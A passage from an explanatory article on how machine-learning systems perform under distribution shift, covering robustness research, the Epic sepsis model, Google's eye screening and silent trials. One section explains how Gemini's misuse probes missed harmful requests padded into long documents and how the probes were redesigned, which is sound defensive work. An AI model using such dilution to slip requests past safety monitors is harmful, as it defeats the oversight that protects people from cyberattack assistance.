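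The line appears when accuracy is plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues had already suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

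accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill s. This holds for every test set, each with its own μ and σ, so models' probit-scale accuracies on any two test sets fall on a straight line.

A smaller drop in percentage points does not by itself show that a model is more robust. Suppose a new set of images lowers every model's score by 0.4 on the probit scale. A model with 80% accuracy then falls to 67%, and a model with 95% accuracy falls to 89%. The second model loses 6 points instead of 13 only because it was more accurate to begin with.

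The bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved limits how far the two error rates can differ, but it doesn't predict how far they will differ for a given model. In these experiments, out-of-distribution accuracy was far below in-distribution accuracy but still highly predictable from it.

Buyers cannot always rely on the best ordinary score to choose a model, because this pattern has exceptions. One of the clearest is medical. On the WILDS tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose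 to 0.93.

The line can even slope downwards, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data and many irrelevant input features are together enough to cause this. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise the mislabelled examples, which may do little harm on familiar data but adds errors when those features change. The researchers proved a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Shortcuts can make the problem worse, because models tend to rely more on a simple shortcut than on the more complicated features that determine the answer.

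Miller and colleagues proved that models must fall approximately on a line in a simplified case with two categories and a shift in a random direction. The proof requires the direction to be unrelated to the models. An attacker who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts particular ones, and the models then no longer fall on a line. If developers train a model on additional data that reflects the coming shift, it may end up above the line, performing better under the shift than the line predicts.

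### More data, and broader data

A developer can thus improve a model's performance under new conditions in two ways. One is to make the model better overall, which moves it up the line. The other is to lift it above the line, so that it does better on new data than its ordinary score predicts. Researchers call the height above the line "effective robustness".

More training data from the same source raises accuracy on both test sets but doesn't change the relationship between the two accuracies. Miller and colleagues trained models on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and accuracy rose on both test sets while the models stayed on the same line.

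Broader training data sometimes changes the relationship between a model's accuracy on the original data and its accuracy on new data. Developers can pretrain a model on a large, varied collection, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a specific task. In all three of the tasks that Miller and colleagues compared most closely, models pretrained on ImageNet did better on new data. On the wildlife photographs, these models followed a different line from models trained on wildlife photographs alone. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, they moved further up the same line. The researchers guess, but did not test, that ImageNet helps with a new wildlife camera because it shows objects from many angles, which doesn't help with satellites because they always look straight down. For the tissue slides, pretraining on ImageNet did not make results at the new hospital more predictable.

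Testing models without fine-tuning shows more clearly where the loss comes from. All ten CIFAR-10 categories also occur in ImageNet, so an ImageNet model can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on them. Its training should therefore give it no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test over the re-collected one. Its two scores were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10, but it still did worse on the re-collected pictures. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from models learning peculiarities of their training collection and partly from the new pictures being somewhat harder for them.

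CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and accompanying text, can classify images using only a written description of each category. Miller and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10. Both were slightly above the ordinary line but below the line for ImageNet models used without fine-tuning. Two models tested on one set of small images provide limited evidence about CLIP, but the results suggest that a broad training set doesn't guarantee a large gain on every shift.

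Fine-tuning can also reduce the benefit. Miller and colleagues describe parallel work in which pretrained models became more accurate during fine-tuning while their effective robustness declined. In their own experiments, models adapted in limited ways were closer to the ordinary line than unadapted models. So when a company adapts a general model to its own data, the version that scores best on that data may have lost some of the robustness that made the general model attractive.

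### Special training methods

Augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its examples, such as rotated, recoloured or blurred images. On the tissue slides, strong augmentation greatly reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but did not eliminate them. Miller and colleagues say the shift comes largely from how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. If so, this result makes sense, because changing the colours of training images imitates some of that variation.

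Augmentation helps less when the developer guesses wrong about what will change. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other types. Koh and colleagues cite a case in which training with artificial blur improved performance on naturally blurry photographs, but also one in which a method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs consistently made them less robust on satellite images.

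Training against deliberate attacks has had mixed results on natural shifts. Recht and colleagues tested an attack-resistant CIFAR-10 model on their new pictures, and its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend among ordinary models would predict from its original score. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence made predictions much more stable under slight image changes such as tilting or brightening, even though attackers had found a way around it.

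Group-robust training changes the goal of training itself. Instead of the average loss over all examples, the program minimizes the loss of the group d that currently does worst:

min over θ of max over d of E_d[ℓ(θ)]

Group-robust training would keep the pedestrian detector from adopting the adjustment that gained one point by day and lost ten at night, since night is already its worst group. The method needs training examples from each group, usually labeled by group. Related methods look for features that predict the answer the same way at every hospital or camera in the training data, in the hope that those features will also work at new ones.

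Koh and colleagues tried existing methods of this kind on WILDS, and the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance remained. WILDS contains only shifts that hurt the performance of models trained in the ordinary way, so it was a demanding test, but those are also the shifts the methods were designed to handle.

### Language models with new users

A further difficulty in experiments on language models is that a chatbot's reply is often neither right nor wrong. Seegmiller and Preum therefore compared a model fine-tuned on one group's prompts with a copy fine-tuned on a second group's, using new prompts from the second group. They tested 192 shifts from one group to another, with 100 prompts each and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They fine-tuned 81 models on the first groups' prompts, starting from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion.

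| What differed between the groups | Number of shifts | Similarity of prompts (1 = same) | Comparisons lost by the model trained on the first group | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The researchers' "73% average loss" is the average of the three percentages in the fourth column, not a 73% fall in performance. Two equally good models would each lose half of their comparisons if there were no ties.

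On this reading, the passage of time reduced performance only a little. The older model lost only slightly more often than it won, although the gap tended to grow as its training data aged. The loss was small partly because the newer model was trained on prompts from the whole period up to the month of the test, so both models learned from many of the same months. In the other two comparisons, the models learned from entirely separate groups.

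The results for different types of user are harder to explain. Seegmiller and Preum grouped people by how early they started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. By the similarity score, these groups differed slightly less than prompts from different months did, yet the model trained on a different group from the test users almost never won. One possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. A model trained on those users' prompts would have seen near copies of the test prompts, an advantage that has little to do with handling a new type of user.

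A larger model did not help. Across types of user, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of its comparisons and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 88%. Both models are small by current standards, and each copy was trained on at most about 10,000 prompts. The experiment is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' requests and then gains a different kind of customer. A general chatbot trained on requests from all over the world would probably lose less performance.

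### Changed numbers in arithmetic problems

Mathematics problems have definite answers, so the loss is easier to measure. In one problem from the experiment by Barker and colleagues, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36.

The researchers report falls of 12 to 26 percentage points on GSM8K, but they altered only problems that one of the three models, GPT-OSS, had solved, and then measured every model's fall from 100%. That baseline is fair for GPT-OSS, which fell by 12 points. The other two models had not solved all of these problems before they were altered, so 100% overstates their starting scores.

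| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |

The original scores cover all the problems, including those that GPT-OSS got wrong. On MAWPS, a set of shorter problems, all three models scored higher after the change, which suggests that the selected problems were easier. The same selection probably makes the fall on GSM8K look smaller than it is. The true loss for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 is probably between the small difference in the table and the 19 and 26 points that Barker and colleagues report.

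An automatic procedure wrote and checked the altered problems. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed all the checks, compared with 94% for MAWPS. A few faulty problems may still have passed, and some answers may have been marked wrong because the model ran out of space or used an unexpected format. On MultiArith, the third and simplest set, GPT-OSS solved all 570 altered problems. The researchers tested only open models, so the results do not show how the strongest commercial models would perform.

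### Detectors of machine-written text

Schools and publishers use detectors to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The texts constantly include new topics and output from new AI models, and a false alarm can lead to a false accusation. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, for this task, and it matched or beat most of the specialised detectors they compared it with. They then measured how much machine-written text it caught while wrongly flagging only 1% of human-written texts.

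On MAGE, a large mixed collection, the detector caught 80% of machine-written texts when it had trained on all ten kinds of text. When the researchers left one kind out of training and tested on it, the detector caught 59% on average, ranging from 27% for news articles to 87% for online debates. AUC fell only from 0.982 to 0.934, so a buyer who looked at AUC alone would have missed most of the drop in detection.

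The detector would do worse in practice than these figures suggest, because they depend on somebody adjusting the threshold for each new topic to keep false alarms at 1%. This requires texts on that topic known to be human-written. Without the adjustment, the detector gave 60% of the human-written texts on unfamiliar topics at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Ovadia and colleagues found the same overconfidence when they showed letters to models trained on digits.

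The loss depended heavily on what changed. In a second collection, made up of academic writing, detectors sorted texts into human-written, machine-written and mixed. Accuracy was 93.7% under familiar conditions and 92.7% on texts by AI models the detector had never seen. It was 72.7% on essays from an English-language exam, an unfamiliar kind of text, and 67.7% with both changes at once. A detector trained only on scientific peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE, hardly better than flagging texts at random. The detector trained on MAGE caught 90% in an early collection of ChatGPT answers, more than on its own test set.

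Training on several collections helped, but performance on a new collection remained far below the in-distribution level. A small amount of data from the new topic also helped. Shen and colleagues prepared a version of the detector that could adapt quickly, gave it ten human and ten machine-written texts on the unfamiliar topic, and combined its answers with those of the original. The share of machine-written texts caught in MAGE rose from 59% to 69%, recovering about half of the drop from 80%. Further training on a larger set of labelled exam essays almost closed the gap in the academic collection, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%. The last two methods require texts from the new setting whose authorship is certain, and these become harder to collect as more people write with AI.

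## What happened when deployed systems met unfamiliar conditions?

When a system does worse in a working hospital than its developer expected, researchers often do not know what changed, unlike in a controlled test, and finding the reason can take years. One of the best-documented examples is a model that predicts sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognize as it develops. More than half of American hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported that it had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

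Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised an alert in nearly one stay in five, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The alerts therefore might have helped about one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

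The researchers mainly blamed Epic's definition of sepsis for what looks like a model failing on patients from a new hospital. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores from after clinicians had intervened. The two teams therefore labeled similar patients differently, so part of the performance gap would have appeared even if the patients had been exactly alike. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

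The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by starting treatment. An alert at that point is of little use. This resembles the chest-tube shortcut in X-rays of collapsed lungs. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

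The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites evaluations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where there were more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. AUC stays the same under pure label shift, so the patients must have differed in more than their rate of sepsis. One plausible reason for the worse performance is that a very ill cancer patient without sepsis can look much like a patient who has it.

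### The same model during the Covid-19 pandemic

In spring 2020, the patients in 24 US hospitals changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but the number of sepsis alerts per day rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

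Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, and the actual figure was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the patients who remained or arrived, whose records the model scored as more like sepsis.

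The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. Some of the alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients admitted with Covid-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they pointed out that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead to the wrong response.

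### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can train it further on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed its use in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version there. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its claim was close to what outsiders found.

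| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could assess | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases the model could not assess | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

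The second row shows why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. An alert threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory. The same threshold would have caught fewer in Michigan, where catching 60% required a threshold of 14.

The last row concerns patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them, so the researchers left them out. In Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total. The size of this group depends on how fast a hospital can draw and analyse blood, not on the model.

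False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

The new scores may also be slightly too good. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and doctors could see the model's alerts. An alert might therefore have led doctors to order the culture and antibiotics that made the alert count as correct, much as the bank's forecasts in the earlier example helped cause defaults. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

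A test without visible alerts avoids this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version this way on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. They had trained it on visits to the same hospitals in early 2023. They found no decline in its performance during the test, which lasted less than six months in 2024.

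They then scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one they had used in training, and 0.85 under the one used for public-health statistics. Changing the definition alone therefore moved the AUC by up to 0.09. The gap between Epic's claim for the first version and the Michigan result was 0.13 to 0.20, so different definitions could plausibly explain much of it.

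The choice of patients matters as much. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Most of these patients were clearly not septic, so they are easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the training definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The mix of patients may help explain the differences between the four health systems in the table. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model did best, compared with about 22 hours in Michigan and 30 in Oregon.

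As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

The sepsis model gave wrong answers. A system for eye screening in Thailand caused trouble by giving no answer at all.

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists when Google Health began its study there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's model could in principle deliver one in less than ten minutes with over 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had already tested the model on Thai patients, using 25,326 photographs from the country's screening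 programme, but that test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's system. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google had trained the system on high-quality images and set it to reject any picture below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures.

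Rejecting an unclear image is safer than guessing, as long as a person can deal with the rejected cases. When the system rejected an image in Thailand, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the picture, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing it. The system also had to send every image over the internet, and one nurse said a slow connection had allowed only ten screenings in the first two hours of a day.

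The researchers improved the procedure during the study without changing the model. They had eye specialists review each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records and decide whether a visit was necessary, instead of referring every patient with a rejected image (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

When the model did give an answer, it was usually right. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same images. Both cleared about 95% of the other patients. Testers who looked only at these figures would have missed the problem nurses noticed every day.

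The system still often refused to grade photographs in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American eye doctors check a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. Among the photographs clear enough to grade, the system recognized 97.0% of severe cases as severe and rated the rest as moderate, so all of these patients still got a referral. The sample contained 146 severe cases, so the true share of missed referrals could be as high as about 2%. The researchers also dropped photographs the doctors could not agree on, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

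The system refused 20.9% of the photographs. The doctors considered 13.1% too poor to grade, so more than half of the refusals were probably due to bad pictures and the rest to a cautious setting. Google could relax the setting, but the model would then have to grade less clear images. The system refused photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest this is because cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully are more common in older people.

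### Longer inputs to a language model

A recent example from Google involves a change in the length of the text. Google DeepMind uses small classifiers called probes to recognize when users ask its Gemini models for help with a cyberattack. A probe reads the numbers that the language model computes internally for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation.

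Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. In the terms of this subject it is a covariate shift, because a harmful request is just as harmful in the middle of a long document. The simplest kind of probe shows how the failure can arise. It gives each token a score and takes the average:

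f = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of internal numbers for token j, w is a list of weights the probe learned in training, and n is the number of tokens. The probe flags an input if f is above a threshold.

Suppose the probe flags an input when the average score of its tokens is above zero. A harmful request consists of 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 50)/100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same request into a document so that the total is 10,000 tokens, the average is (200 − 9,950)/10,000 = −0.98, and the probe does not flag it.

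The obvious remedy, training on long inputs, made training more than ten times as expensive, so the researchers instead changed how the probe combines the scores. One design picks out the highest-scoring tokens. Another calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. In the example, the highest such average is 4 however long the document is. But a longer text has more passages that could score highly by accident, so designers also have to check for false alarms on long harmless inputs.

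The new designs did better on long inputs, and Google drew on the results when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. Unlike the hospitals, Google knew in advance which change to expect. The researchers kept long inputs out of the training data and used them only in the final test, which revealed the weakness.

### Fitting a system to local conditions

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examines an assistant that Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built after several earlier versions. The first version had no AI and used decision trees in the electronic patient record to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. These fixed rules could not cover the wide variety of cases a clinician there sees in a day.

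Penda then tried an assistant based on a large language model and saw some improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback. These observations were qualitative, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors the assistant prevented. Penda also learned that the assistant had to step in at important decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts, and that Penda had to work closely with clinicians to get more of them to use it. It developed the later version, AI Consult, with these lessons in mind.

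Even an accurate model can fail if staff ignore its alerts. At one large American health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The commentary contrasts this with TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins University developed with continuing advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a study at several hospitals, TREWS was associated with fewer deaths from sepsis and faster antibiotic treatment. The commentary describes clinicians' involvement as a major reason for the better results, but notes that the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

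Fitting a system to local conditions can also mean adjusting a single number, such as its threshold. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 breast-screening sites in London, where researchers ran an AI system on mammograms without letting it affect anyone's care. During the trial, they tracked the share of women it would have called back for further tests and adjusted the threshold for local conditions. A hospital can do this before using the system in patients' care.

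### The limits of case reports

Failures go unreported when nobody notices them. In the Michigan study of the first Epic model, there were about 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 hospital stays. Over the same number of stays, the model raised 181 alerts, of which 22 were right, and missed the other 44 cases. Doctors noticed the false alarms, but a patient whose sepsis the model missed looked like any other patient whose condition had worsened. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a model works across a population. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone independent of Epic had evaluated it.

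Published cases are a biased sample of the failures that people notice. Striking failures attract researchers and journalists, but a hospital has little reason to write a paper about a system that worked as expected for a year. Developers have reasons to publish successes and not disappointments. Published cases also don't show how often systems fail, since five known failures could come from ten systems or a thousand. American regulators had cleared the first AI device for eye disease seven years before Brant and colleagues published what they believed was the first large report on how any such approved device had performed after release.

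Even well-documented failures seldom show how much of the loss in performance came from distribution shift. Measuring this requires changing one factor and keeping the rest the same, as Dutta and colleagues did when they scored identical predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The study of Epic's second version did not isolate the effect of local training in this way. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients before they switched it on, so its better results could have come from that training, the new type of model, or Epic's other changes.

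## How can a system be tested for conditions it has not yet met?

Nobody can test a system in every condition it might meet, so testers start by stating the conditions in which it is meant to work, which engineers call its operating domain. A driverless taxi's operating domain covers the streets, speeds, weather and times of day in which the car may drive itself. For a medical model, it might cover patients' ages, types of scanner and hospital departments.

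### The operating domain

A written operating domain can also serve as a test plan. If it lists five types of road, four kinds of weather, four levels of traffic and three levels of light, it contains 240 combinations. Testers who don't have time for all of them can test every pair of values together at least once. That takes a few dozen tests, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wet road, low sun and heavy traffic. Testers can then add tests for common or dangerous conditions, and a few just outside the domain to check that the system stops or asks for help.

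Car-safety standards give manufacturers a reason to limit the conditions in which a car operates. Lohn explains that the standards grade each hazard from A to D by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could regain control. A life-threatening failure that nobody can control gets a D, the strictest grade, if the situation is common, but only an A if it is very rare. Keeping a car away from snow can therefore lower the grade of a fault that matters only on snow.

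The weakness of a written domain is that it contains only the factors somebody thought of.

### Other places, later years and smaller groups

External validation, which tests a system on data from other places or times, is relatively cheap because the data often already exist. It can reveal the effects of changes in patients, equipment and record-keeping. Yet many products reach the market with little external validation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 marketed systems that analyse images of the eye. It found no published evidence for 19% of them and only one validation study for another 22%. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer.

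Testing a model at a new hospital does not necessarily reveal that it relies on a shortcut, such as identifying collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Salaudeen and Koyejo, who found that many datasets used to test models on new data show the "accuracy on the line" pattern, in which models that score better on ordinary tests also score better on the new data. On such datasets, a model can use every correlation it learned in training and still do well, so a good score is no evidence that it avoids shortcuts. Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend test data on which the pattern does not hold. For collapsed lungs, that could mean X-rays of untreated patients, who do not yet have chest tubes.

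Testing a model on data from later years shows how its performance changes over time. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed, trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right total. The increase in error is somewhat exaggerated because the 0.04 figure comes from the training data. A test that stopped in 2019 would have missed most of the deterioration, which came between 2020 and 2022.

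Testers can also break results down by subgroup to see what would happen if the mix of users changed. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) did this for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for an obstruction. Sensitivity was at least 95% for both sexes, both sides of the body, all three makes of ultrasound machine and every postal area that had cases to detect. Specificity varied more, and was 48% when the swelling was on the left.

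Sensitivity for girls was 100%, but only six of the 75 obstructed kidneys in the test came from girls. A model that misses 39% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 75 observations came from only 28 patients and so were not independent. Subgroup results also cannot reveal a problem in a group that nobody recorded.

### Stress tests and simulation

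In a stress test, testers deliberately alter the inputs to try conditions missing from their data. Lohn tested five image classifiers on a thousand ImageNet photographs, applying ten kinds of alteration at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly declined gradually instead of collapsing. Every classifier did worse when many small patches covered part of the picture, as falling snow might, than when one large patch covered the same area. No classifier was best at everything; Inception, for example, did comparatively well with noise but badly with changes in brightness. More recently, Barker and colleagues tested language models the same way, by changing the numbers in school mathematics problems.

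Artificial changes can be harder or easier than real ones. Lohn cites results for Deep Speech 2, an early neural speech recogniser, which got 21.6% of words wrong in recordings with real background noise and 42.6% wrong with simulated noise. Human listeners also did worse with simulated noise, getting 31.3% of words wrong compared with 11.8% for real noise. A tester who used only simulated noise would have expected the system to make about twice as many errors as it made with real noise.

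Testers can also simulate the whole environment. According to *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), developers commonly test self-driving cars in simulation first, then on closed tracks and finally on public roads. A simulator can make a simulated child run in front of the car thousands of times, at different speeds and in different light, which nobody could do safely on a street.

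The drawback of simulation is the "reality gap", the difference between the simulator and the world. If a simulator does not reproduce how low sun dazzles a camera, testers will not discover that the car fails in low sun, even after a billion simulated miles. Some developers narrow the gap by driving a real car on an empty track while a computer feeds it simulated traffic.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but nobody acts on its output. The system receives whatever the hospital's equipment and software produce that day, including changes that nobody thought to put in the operating domain.

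The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When Kwong and colleagues ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected that the drop came from a change in the patients, who were younger than the original group and more often had the obstruction on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

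The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The second trial is the fairer test, because the researchers had used the first to find the fault.

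Other silent trials have found smaller losses. *From prediction to practice* reports a silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, the model's AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in the earlier validation. Its most informative input was the recorded reason for the appointment. That reason was "None Given" for 13% to 15% of appointments in the early training years but later for only 5% or 6%, so better record-keeping may have made the model worse. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* also reports that a model that predicts deaths after surgery performed only slightly worse on new patients.

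In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a system built on a large language model to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of side effects it found with the share of its positive results that were right, and equals 1 when both are perfect. On 263 old notes, the system scored 0.92 for current side effects. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

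The comparison is not exact, because the silent trial's scores combine judgements about severity, cause and certainty. But the system had scored above 0.9 on each of these with the old notes, so combining them is unlikely to explain the fall alone. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in how doctors write notes and in the mix of patients. Label shift may contribute, since F1 falls when side effects become rarer.

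Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 relevant articles published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians on site found. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

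According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, how long a test must run depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. To see 100 cases of a complication that affects 2% of patients, a hospital needs about 5,000 patients. If the model predicts death within six months, the hospital must also wait six months after the last prediction.

In a silent trial, nobody sees the system's output, so it cannot affect the outcome the way alerts may have in the sepsis study. This also means the trial cannot show whether staff would ignore the alerts, trust them too much or change their own work because of them.

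### Staged rollout and randomised trials

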